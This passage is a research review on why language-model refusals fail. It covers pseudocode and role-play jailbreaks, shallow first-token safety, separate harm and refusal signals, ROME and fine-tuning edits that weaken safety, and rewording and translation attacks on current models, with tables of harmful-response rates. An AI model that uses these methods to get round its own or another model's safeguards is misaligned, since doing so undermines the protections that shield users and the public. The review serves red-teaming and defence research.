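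The evidence came from changing small parts of successful attacks on GPT-4. One attack told the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase. Replacing that phrase with a simple greeting made the attack stop working. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. Reversing the rules to encourage apologies led GPT-4 to give no harmful answers to any prompt in the set. The attacks therefore depended on their exact instructions, and merely adding instructions did not have the same effect.

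A related clue comes from *SpecCloak*, in which Chen and colleagues studied five models and found a direction in each one's internal states that separates requests to produce code from requests to explain or review it. They derived the direction from 64 harmless programming tasks and tested it on another 64. When they rewrote harmful requests as specifications, the internal states of all five models moved towards the code-producing end.

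They then used 16 harmless tasks to test what moves a model in that direction. Asking for code only, rather than code with an explanation, increased the reading by 0.17 to 0.49. Switching the layout from ordinary prose to separate fields changed it by no more than 0.025 either way. Asking for code alone therefore had a much larger effect than making the request look technical, as the competing-objectives explanation would predict.

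That does not yet show that the demand for code causes the missing refusals. Chen and colleagues turned every refusal they tested into some other response by adding the average internal difference between a specification and an ordinary request. But that difference is not the code direction, and it includes the effect of removing risk words. Random changes of the same size also stopped 42 of 63 refusals in Qwen3, often by making its output nonsensical. Chen and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the code direction is the cause.

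Other evidence comes from prompts that don't involve code. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studied a jailbreak that gets a model to continue a text already begun. It identified attention heads that promote safety and others that promote continuing, and made the model safer by strengthening the first group and counteracting the second. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and instructions about the task and its output. Averaged over four models, adding the instructions to a scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 54 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.

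Competing objectives has a weakness as an explanation of the TechHazardQA results, because the prose prompt also contained an instruction, so refusing either prompt meant disobeying one. It could explain the gap between the two prompts only if the instruction to write a function had a stronger effect than the instruction to give only the answer, and the experiment didn't measure that.

Researchers could test the two explanations by asking for answers in strict formats that are common in ordinary conversation, such as a table with fixed columns. If competing objectives explain the effect, these formats should reduce refusals nearly as much as pseudocode does. Under mismatched generalisation, refusals should change little because safety training probably covered these formats.

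### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues, from tests on Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If the model opens with a refusal, it goes on refusing, but if it opens in some other way, safety training has little effect on the rest of the answer.

Asking for a program might weaken refusals more than asking for prose, because the answer may begin differently. Older models refuse in nearly fixed wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, and that Llama 3.1 also relied on one standard sentence. A prose answer can easily begin with such a sentence, but when the user requests a function, the most likely first token may be one that opens a code block, which would make the standard refusal less likely. Newer models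 vary their refusals more and give reasons, so this explanation should fit them less well.

This explanation is also incomplete, because it describes how a refusal goes missing but not why code becomes more likely than "Sorry". SafeDecoding corrects these opening tokens, yet it still let through three times as many harmful answers to instruction prompts as to direct questions. That result isn't decisive, because SafeDecoding's expert model may have been failing to refuse in the same way.

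*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests a way to measure the effect. It calculates how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, averaged over 200 answers. Presenting the training examples in stages produced about three times the total suppression of a standard method. Suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0, up from 3.3, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Running the same calculation on harmful answers in prose and in pseudocode would show whether suppression starts lower or fades sooner in code.

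A simpler experiment would have the model begin every answer with the same neutral sentence, whatever form the request took. If prose is safer only because it leaves room for a refusal at the start, the gap should mostly disappear. Otherwise, the gap must have another cause.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The last explanation is that a model might detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it.

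In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the model's hidden state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. At the first token, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the second they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

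To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different, the researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the hidden states for harmless requests in each direction. Pushing towards harmfulness changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing towards refusal generally left it at "No". A reader objected that "No" answers the question here and is not a refusal, so the second result might show that the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that this direction seems to control fairly shallow refusal words, and that "refusal" describes what it usually does.

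Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the harm signal gets through to the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then calculated

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the average difference between the model's internal states for plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, and δ is the same difference when a role-play prompt surrounds the requests. A score of one means the difference along r is as large as it was for the plain requests, and a score of zero means there is no difference along r.

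When role-play overcame a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Restoring the missing difference there, without changing the prompt, brought refusals back, in some settings for every request. This is good evidence that the model's states at that point influence refusal, although the researchers tested the correction on the same requests they used to build it.

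For programs, the most relevant study is Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*. They took the same two kinds of reading on successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and found a different pattern for each of three types:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm reading before the answer | Refusal reading before the answer | Harm reading during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten request | Low | High | High |
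| Request hidden in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Code was the only framing that lowered both readings before the answer began, so the request looked much like a harmless one. The harm signal returned as the model wrote, but more weakly than under the other two framings. If pseudocode requests behave the same way, the problem starts with recognising the harm, so before the model starts writing, it would not be enough to make it act on what it recognises.

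There are two reasons for caution. First, the code jailbreak disguises the request, which is a bigger change than openly asking for pseudocode. Second, Chua and colleagues derived the direction for their readings before the answer from AdvBench requests and ordinary conversations, nearly all in prose. A direction fitted to prose may give a low reading for code even when the model represents the harm. Results from Chen and colleagues point this way. They compared internal states as a whole and found that those for harmful specifications were further from those for harmless requests than were those for harmful requests in ordinary language without risk words. The models they studied had therefore not simply confused a harmful specification with a harmless one.

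Other work supports the view that information about harm often remains in the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of an answer. The hidden states at those markers separated harmful answers from harmless ones far better than the states at ordinary words, and the separation improved as the answer went on.

Turning that information into a refusal is harder. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) attacked a small Qwen model by supplying the start of its answers. A monitor that read the harm signal caught every harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding the harm direction to the model's states instead restored 71% to 83% of refusals at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' corrections also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 34 percentage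 points in Llama 3.1 and 87 in Gemma 2.

Researchers could find out what happens with programs by taking the TechHazardQA questions in both forms, adding harmless questions in the same two forms, and fitting a separate harm direction for each form. A weak harm signal at the end of a pseudocode request would mean that the model had failed to detect the harm, as gaps in safety training would cause. If the signal were strong there but faded by the start of the answer, that would mean the model had detected the harm but the demand for code had interfered with refusal.

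## What does editing a model do to its refusals?

Editing slightly changes the model's weights while the question stays the same, whereas asking for a program changes the request. ROME, the editing method in the SafeInfer comparison, is meant to change one fact and nothing else. But a single edit can double the rate of harmful answers on one topic and barely change it on others, and in some tests the rate has fallen.

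### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after looking for where a model stores its facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one hidden state at a time from the run without noise to see which ones brought back the answer.

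Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the contribution of the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat the feed-forward part of a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the list of numbers that the layer forms when it reads a subject such as "Space Needle". A matrix of weights, W, turns the key into a value, v, which carries what the model knows about that subject:

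W k ≈ v

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the key for "Space Needle" (k\*), searches for a value (v\*) that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes W so that this key produces this value. The change is "rank-one", meaning that it adds one fixed pattern of numbers to the layer's output, in an amount that depends on the key.

An edit is of little use unless the model also applies the new fact in other sentences. In an example on their website, Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked it about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model treated the tower as being in Rome.

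### Why the change can reach other answers

Rearranging ROME's formula shows what happens to any other key k:

new output = W k + s × (v\* − W k\*)

s = (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The bracket in the first line is the full change the edit makes for its own subject. The number s measures how much the other key overlaps with the edited one. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap, so a subject with an s of 0.3 gets 30% of the change.

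C summarises which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and ROME uses it to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. The change is small, but rarely zero. Harmful requests are uncommon in Wikipedia, so their keys may be less protected.

The content of the edit could matter as well. The value for "Paris" only has to encode a city, but a value that gets a safety-trained model to produce a harmful answer also has to overcome the refusal. It may therefore encode something more general, such as a tendency to comply. The model would then also be more likely to comply with other requests whose keys overlap with the edited one.

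Another possibility is that ROME directly disturbs the parts of the network that produce refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) locates refusal behaviour in feed-forward layers and in blocks in the middle of the network, and ROME rewrites feed-forward weights. But for TechHazardQA, Banerjee and colleagues edited the fifth of Llama-2's 32 layers, which is nearer the start than the middle. They also tried the first and third layers, and editing a later layer led to fewer harmful programs on some topics and more on others. This is not what we would expect if the damage came mainly from changing a particular refusal layer.

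### One edit with harmful content

Hazra and colleagues edited a single harmful answer into undefended Llama-2 7B, then asked it the remaining questions on the same topic and roughly 150 questions on other topics. They repeated this for six topics in NicheHazardQA, starting each time from the unedited model. The averages in the last row are calculated from their results.

| Topic of the edit (number of questions) | Harmful answers on the same topic, % | Harmful answers on other topics, % |
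|---|---|---|
| Fake news and propaganda (54) | 30.1 → 66.0 | 30.4 → 34.5 |
| Conspiracy theories (47) | 19.5 → 67.3 | 38.7 → 37.3 |
| Weapons technology (83) | 35.3 → 74.3 | 26.4 → 28.5 |
| Hate speech (74) | 24.6 → 53.4 | 35.4 → 38.1 |
| Cruelty and violence (79) | 30.7 → 52.5 | 33.3 → 35.4 |
| Controlling learners' thoughts (41) | 30.7 → 38.4 | 24.3 → 29.1 |
| Average | 28.5 → 58.7 | 31.4 → 33.8 |

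The percentages come from small numbers of questions. Those for fake news fit 16 harmful answers out of 53 before the edit and 35 after it. For controlling learners' thoughts, the rise of almost eight points is only about three answers. Each topic's result also comes from a single edit, made from a randomly chosen question, so a small rise may only mean that the edit was weak.

Even so, the columns differ too consistently for this to be an accident. ROME keys each edit to the subject of a sentence, and in these edits the subject was often the name of a whole topic. Other questions on that topic would have similar keys, so much of the change would apply to them too.

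The small rise in harmful answers on other topics is the net result of changes in both directions. After the fake-news edit, Hazra and colleagues found that about 24 answers on other topics went from harmless to harmful, while 18 went the other way. On fake news itself, 22 got worse and three got better. The edit therefore seems to have changed answers well outside its topic, but without pushing them in any clear direction. Some of these changes may only be the model answering differently when asked twice, since there was no control in which the unedited model answered the questions again.

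The effect was much smaller on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions grouped under ten school subjects such as history and mathematics. On average, the rate of harmful responses rose from 21.7% to 24.8% in the edited subject and stayed at about 22% in the others. It rose by ten points for education, did not change for science and mathematics, and fell slightly for health (10.8% to 8.8%) and business (26.7% to 22.5%). Questions about history have less in common than questions about conspiracy theories, so their keys probably overlap less. The edits may also have been milder.

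The damage depends heavily on the model and the editing method. Editing raised Mistral's average rate of harmful answers across the six NicheHazardQA topics only from 30.0% to 32.8%, but its rate on hate speech rose from 11% to 39%, while its rate on fake news fell from 47% to 24%. The average for Google's Gemma rose from 16.2% to 24.2%. An edit turned 33% of answers from harmless to harmful on the small Llama-2, but only 13% on the 13-billion-weight version.

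Hazra and colleagues also edited the small Llama-2 with MEMIT, a method from ROME's developers that can write thousands of facts into a model. This raised the average from 28.0% to 35.0%, a quarter of the rise with ROME. When the prompts also asked the model to think step by step, ROME still raised the rate by 14 points, but MEMIT did not raise it. The edited model in the SafeInfer comparison was the small Llama-2 with a ROME edit, the worst of these combinations.

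A harmful-response rate also doesn't measure how severe the responses are. When both versions of the model gave a harmful answer, Hazra and colleagues found that the edited model's answer tended to be more extreme. For example, a subtle stereotype might become open discrimination. They read the answers but did not score their severity, so this is an impression, though a plausible one.

### Edits with harmless content

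People who edit models usually want to correct a fact, so harmless edits matter more in practice. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) compiled NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 edits that have harmless questions and answers but can still make a model less safe. They made one edit at a time to Llama-2 with ROME and tested the undefended model on five sets of harmful questions.

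| Question set | Unedited, % | After a harmless edit, % |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.81 | 25.19 |
| DangerousQA | 8.50 | 13.50 |
| HarmfulQA | 23.99 | 25.18 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55 | 38.43 |
| HEx-PHI | 42.42 | 43.64 |

All five rates rose slightly. On AdvBench, the increase was 28 answers out of 520, just more than chance would easily produce. On HEx-PHI, it was four out of 330, a negligible change.

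The researchers chose these edits because they tended to weaken safety, so the results show that a harmless edit can do some damage, but not that a typical one does. If the worst edits they found worsened the AdvBench score by about five points, an ordinary correction probably does less damage. A fair estimate of the typical effect would need a random sample of harmless edits, including those that have no effect.

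Banerjee and colleagues found the opposite in the SafeInfer comparison. An edit with harmful content lowered the undefended rate on four of the six question sets, halving it on HEx-PHI, and clearly raised it only on NicheHazardQA. This difference fits the idea that damage stays close to the topic of the edit. NicheHazardQA is organised by topic, while AdvBench, HEx-PHI and DangerousQA mix many subjects, so most of their questions would overlap little with any one edit. That explains why the rates on those three sets did not rise, but not why they fell.

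In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra and colleagues tested an edited Llama-2 on XSTest. It refused 16.1% of the harmless questions, slightly fewer than the 17.8% it refused before editing. This is some evidence that the edit in the SafeInfer paper did not simply make Llama-2 quicker to refuse. The edit they tested may not have been the same one, but the model and method were.

Noise may be a simpler explanation, at least for DangerousQA. Three papers by this group report rates of 3.7%, 8.5% and 12.5% for undefended, unedited Llama-2 on that set. The 8.8-point gap between the lowest and highest is larger than any of the changes that the papers attribute to editing (up 4.2 points, up 5.0 and down 4.5). The halving on HEx-PHI is too large for this explanation, and its cause remains unclear.

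### What do 18.9% and 56.7% compare?

According to the TechHazardQA paper's abstract, a single edit increased the tendency to give unethical answers as programs "in comparison to text responses" from an average of 18.9% to 56.7%. But the paper's table shows that unedited Llama-2 7B already gave harmful pseudocode in response to about 80% of questions on several topics.

The figures of 18.9 and 56.7 points both measure how much higher the harmful-response rate is for pseudocode than for prose. The 18.9 is the average for four unedited models, including Mistral and Mixtral, which lowered the average because they were less harmful in pseudocode than in prose. The 56.7 is for edited Llama-2 7B alone, which already had a gap of 58.5 points before editing.

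The same mix-up affects the paper's other two comparisons, which added sample answers or a request for steps. The table shows all three recalculated for Llama-2 7B, averaged over the seven topics.

| Style of prompt | Pseudocode, % | Prose, % | Gap for Llama-2 7B, points | Gap given in the abstract, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.6 → 85.8 | 24.1 → 29.1 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 18.9 → 56.7 |
| With steps | 86.9 → 82.6 | 14.6 → 26.0 | 72.3 → 56.6 | 31.9 → 56.6 |
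| With sample answers | 75.2 → 94.1 | 29.3 → 28.5 | 45.9 → 65.7 | 22.8 → 65.7 |

With plain prompts, the edit made both kinds of answer slightly more harmful, by three points in pseudocode and five in prose. The paper's statement that editing widened the gap for plain prompts is therefore wrong for this model. With steps, the gap narrowed because prose became more harmful and pseudocode less so. The edit widened the gap only with sample answers, by about 20 points, and it did so in all seven topics. This result deserves more attention than the headline figure because people often put sample answers in prompts.

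The results for other edited models are far more worrying, but they don't look reliable. With plain prompts, the rate of harmful pseudocode rose from 47% to 87% for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 and from 63% to 89% for Mistral. However, the three edited models have almost the same rates on every topic, within seven percentage points for pseudocode and four for prose, although their rates were far apart before editing. Mistral's rate for prose fell from 66% to 32%, which brought it into line with Llama-2. Editing one layer of each model is unlikely to make three models so similar. The near-identical Llama-2 results on AdvBench and NicheHazardQA, in the same paper, raise a similar doubt. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the results for the small Llama-2 are the only ones worth using.

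### Dozens of edits, and thousands

A deployed model would need many corrections. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied long sequences of ordinary factual edits to Llama-2, Mistral and several smaller models. With most methods, the models kept their general abilities for the first 20 or so edits. After that, some methods, including ROME, caused a marked decline, while PMET did little harm even after hundreds of edits. Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly than those that were only pretrained, and with ROME, larger models declined more slowly than smaller ones.

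Li and colleagues then made 10,000 edits in a row with three methods, including ROME. The models responded to every input with an empty string or random characters.

Li and colleagues also measured safety and concluded that a few dozen edits can compromise it, even in safety-trained models. However, scores for many editing methods improved once a model had received 100 edits. They suspect this happened because the edits had badly disrupted the model's knowledge, which is plausible because guessing can score fairly well on both safety tests. One test, ToxiGen, asks the model to sort statements into two classes. Random guessing gets about half of these right, so a broken model can outscore a working one that got less than half right. The other test was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

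Neither test includes requests that the model should refuse, so the study is only indirect evidence about refusals. Counting harmful answers would not have measured refusals directly either, because a model that produces only empty strings scores zero, just like one that refuses everything.

This kind of breakdown cannot explain the lower rates in the SafeInfer paper, because one edit does not do that much damage. In the first study of single edits, Hazra and colleagues measured Llama-2's accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, at 46.86% before an edit and 46.82% after it.

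### Harmful edits to newer models

More recent work has focused on people who edit a model to cause harm and then pass it on. *Position* (2025) argues that editing language models poses serious safety risks. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such edits, covering misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. Editing with ROME to plant false facts raised the share of questions for which the model gave the planted answer from 22% to 99% in Llama 3 8B, from 24% to 87% in Mistral 7B and from 21% to 99% in Qwen2.5 7B.

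The edits were much less precise than ROME's design suggests. Only 42% of Llama 3's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, as did 50% of Mistral's and 41% of Qwen2.5's. WISE, which Mao and colleagues class as a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, planted the false facts at least as well and changed none of the unrelated answers. Adding a fact therefore doesn't have to cause these side effects, which come from how ROME stores it.

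Llama 3's scores on standard tests barely changed after ROME edits with unsafe content. Its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 85.2% to 84.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. An average can stay about the same while individual answers change in both directions, as they did on unrelated topics in Hazra and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who checked a downloaded model only with general benchmarks would probably miss the edits.

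Mao and colleagues could detect ROME edits with a small classifier that used the model's outputs and internal states, but it did not work well on editing methods it had not been trained on. They also found such edits hard to undo without the original weights.

*EditRisk-Bench* measures whether the planted knowledge takes hold and spreads to related questions. It does not count how many unrelated harmful requests the model stops refusing, which Hazra and colleagues measured in 2024. So it is still unknown whether the doubling on Llama-2 would occur in newer models. Their experiment would be easy to repeat, as it needs only a few hundred questions and one edit per topic.

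### Edits aimed at refusal, and fine-tuning

ROME edits change refusals by accident or as a side effect of inserting knowledge. Changes that target refusal itself have a much larger effect, as the last two rows show.

| Change to the model | What the researchers measured | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful ROME edit, Llama-2 | Harmful answers on the same topic, average of six | 28.5% → 58.7% |
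| One harmful ROME edit, Llama-2 | Harmful answers on other topics, average of six | 31.4% → 33.8% |
| One harmless ROME edit chosen for its damage, Llama-2 | Harmful answers on AdvBench | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Weight edit aimed at refusal, 320-billion-weight model | Refusals on seven sets | 92–100% on six sets, 51% on the other → 8–48% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples designed to weaken refusal, several models | Safety score | Down by over 60% on average |

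The fourth row comes from *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026). Out of 799 prompts, the edited model stopped refusing 546 that the original had refused, and it answered nearly all of them. It refused only two that the original had not. The fake-news edit, by contrast, made 24 answers on other topics worse and 18 better. An edit aimed at refusal changes answers almost entirely in one direction, and the model's large size did not prevent this.

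Fine-tuning, a common way to adapt a model, adjusts many weights using many examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it easily undoes safety training. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also reduced refusals, but not enough to explain the full effect, so the design of the examples mattered. The paper's method also weakened refusals in three closed models that outsiders could fine-tune only in limited ways.

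The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals is harder to determine. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra and colleagues tested three models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. With no defence, these gave harmful answers to 57%, 80% and 92% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 20% for Llama-2's chat model under the same judge. The comparison has no results for the three models before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the difference fine-tuning caused. Some of them may have started from pretrained models that had no safety training to lose.

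### Merging and quantisation

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes less memory. Neither is usually meant to affect refusal, but both change weights throughout the model, whereas ROME changes one matrix.

The closest evidence on merging comes from a step in the *Safety Arithmetic* defence. Hazra and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 on harmful answers, worked out how its weights differed from the original's, and subtracted that difference from the original. Subtracting the whole difference hardly changed the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, which went from 19.8% to 21.7%. When they subtracted only the largest tenth of the differences, the rate fell to 12.9%. This step was meant to make the model safer, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary merge would weaken refusals.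 But it suggests that two merges of the same models could affect refusals quite differently.

The same paper cites 2024 work by Kumar and colleagues that links both fine-tuning and quantisation to greater vulnerability. Quantisation rounds a model's weights without targeting refusals, so its effect is likely to be smaller than that of a deliberate attack and to grow as the rounding gets coarser. Adding quantisation to the table above would require testing one safety-trained model at several levels of precision, with the same harmful requests and the same judge each time.

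## Do current models still depend on how a request is worded?

The large framing effects in the SafeInfer comparison come from two 2023 models, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. In newer models, rewording harmful requests changes the overall rate of harmful answers much less, but it still often changes which requests get a harmful answer.

Zhou and colleagues published the most careful test of whether wording still matters in August 2026. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each worded in five ways. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. All five are newer than Llama-2, though none is among today's strongest.

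### One request in five wordings

The requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench and covered physical harm, computer misuse, fraud and violent crime. Each had its standard English wording and four others:

- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture, with English sentences and Chinese noun phrases
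- an indirect version, which turned the request into a hypothetical question.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect versions of the requests, and translation software produced the translated ones. Every model received the same text. Some earlier studies had asked the model under test to translate or rephrase the request, so their results depended on its skill at rewriting as well as its safety.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether each response contained usable harmful content. They compared its labels with a person's on 185 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was slightly lower for Chinese than for English.

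| Harmful-response rate, % | Standard | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixture | Indirect | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

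The most dangerous wording varied by model. It was the Chinese version for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and the standard wording for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the standard wording on each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. After they corrected for multiple tests, six differences were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording led to fewer harmful answers. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one and two went the other way. In most comparisons few requests changed label, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects.

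A model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful answers halved in Chinese compared with standard English, but its refusals also fell, from 71% to 59%. At least a third of its Chinese responses were therefore neither refusals nor usable harmful content. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, did refuse more often under the indirect wording, with refusals rising from 77% to 86%.

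Zhou and colleagues limited every response to 256 tokens and accept that this could have cut off some of those responses before they became harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so if its reasoning counted towards the limit, there would often have been little room left for an answer. The judge also found that only 82% of the indirect versions kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% of the other rewordings.

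### Counting harm across wordings

The last column of the table is the union, the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one wording:

union rate = (requests with a harmful answer in any wording ÷ all requests) × 100%

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 55 of the 370 requests (14.9%) in the standard wording. It gave harmful answers to another 48 only when they were worded differently, so 103 requests (27.8%) got a harmful answer in at least one wording.

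All five models failed on some reworded requests that they had handled safely in the standard wording. These made up between 5.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 13.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of all 370 requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is 15% of the 315 requests it had handled safely in the standard wording.

Adding more wordings can only enlarge a union, but erratic behaviour by the model or the judge would enlarge it too. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent each request in its standard wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, using the setting that makes a model's output least random. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's label never changed for any request to either model. With 370 requests, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 1%. Rewording exposed 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so random variation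 cannot be the main cause.

The researchers did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap and whose answers are most likely to have been cut short. Its 27.8% figure is therefore less certain than the smaller increases for the two models they did check. In ordinary use, software usually lets a model vary its answers more, and this randomness would make the defences fail on more requests.

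The same requests tended to fail in several wordings. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures had been independent across the five wordings, about 42% of requests would have failed in at least one. On average across the five models, testing a single wording found 53% of the requests that failed in at least one wording, and testing three found 85%. Those percentages apply only to these five wordings, most of which came from the same translation software.

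### Harmless requests also flip

Zhou and colleagues reworded XSTest's 250 harmless prompts in the same ways. The table compares the two kinds of change.

| Changed by rewording, % | Harmful requests that became unsafe | Harmless requests that the model began to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 10.0 |
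| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that a cautious system prompt mostly makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. Rewording requests did not consistently increase or decrease refusals, but it made the models' decisions less predictable for both kinds of request.

The results for harmless requests are weaker evidence, however. A translation may keep only the dangerous meaning of an ambiguous word. If XSTest's question about buying a can of coke becomes one about buying cocaine, refusing it is not a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report how often rewording preserved harmful intent but not how often it preserved harmless intent, and they repeated runs only for harmful requests.

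### How much does this change the 2024 results?

Asking for a program raised the harmful-response rate of undefended Llama-2 from 43% to 87%. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the largest increase from any rewording was six percentage points. This smaller increase may not mean that newer models have mostly overcome the problem.

But none of the five wordings asks for a program. They change the language or the phrasing, and the natural reply is still prose. If asking for code is part of what weakens refusals, a translated question would not reveal it. The study is still good evidence that no single form of request is always the dangerous one. To find out whether asking for a program still doubles the harm, researchers would need to test current models on prose and program versions of the same requests.

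Zhou and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which translating requests into languages with little training text got past GPT-4's safeguards about 79% of the time. They attribute their own smaller effects to better safety in newer models and to earlier studies' failure to check whether the translations kept the harmful intent. The choice of language probably matters too, since models train on a lot of Chinese text and their safety training is therefore more likely to carry over to Chinese.

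The union cannot be calculated from the older results. Unedited Llama-2 with SafeInfer gave harmful answers to 6% of direct questions, 17% of requests for a program and 15% of step-by-step requests. Banerjee and colleagues published only the rate for each form, so a user who tried all three could have succeeded on anywhere from 17% of the questions, if the failures overlapped as much as possible, to 38%, if they did not overlap at all.

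### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic tests its models separately on single harmful messages and on conversations with several turns, and the results often differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion.

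The company also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards it adds for customers. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It seems to have become less ready to refuse, rather than worse at telling malicious requests from the other tasks.

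Results for other recent Claude models also vary by type of test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. The safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its responses, so developers who use the model without them may see worse results. Opus 5 continued to score highly on single requests and rarely refused harmless ones. Anthropic found that it behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, although its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

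Longer conversations give a model more chances to notice what a user is after. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models did. The company had also updated its surveillance test conversations to keep up with new kinds of misuse, so scores from successive reports are comparable only if the older models are also tested on the new version.

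OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people hired to find weaknesses, while refusing fewer harmless ones. It also improved on severe cases where the danger came from the context rather than an explicit request. Together, the safer responses and fewer unnecessary refusals suggest that the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more or less likely to refuse.

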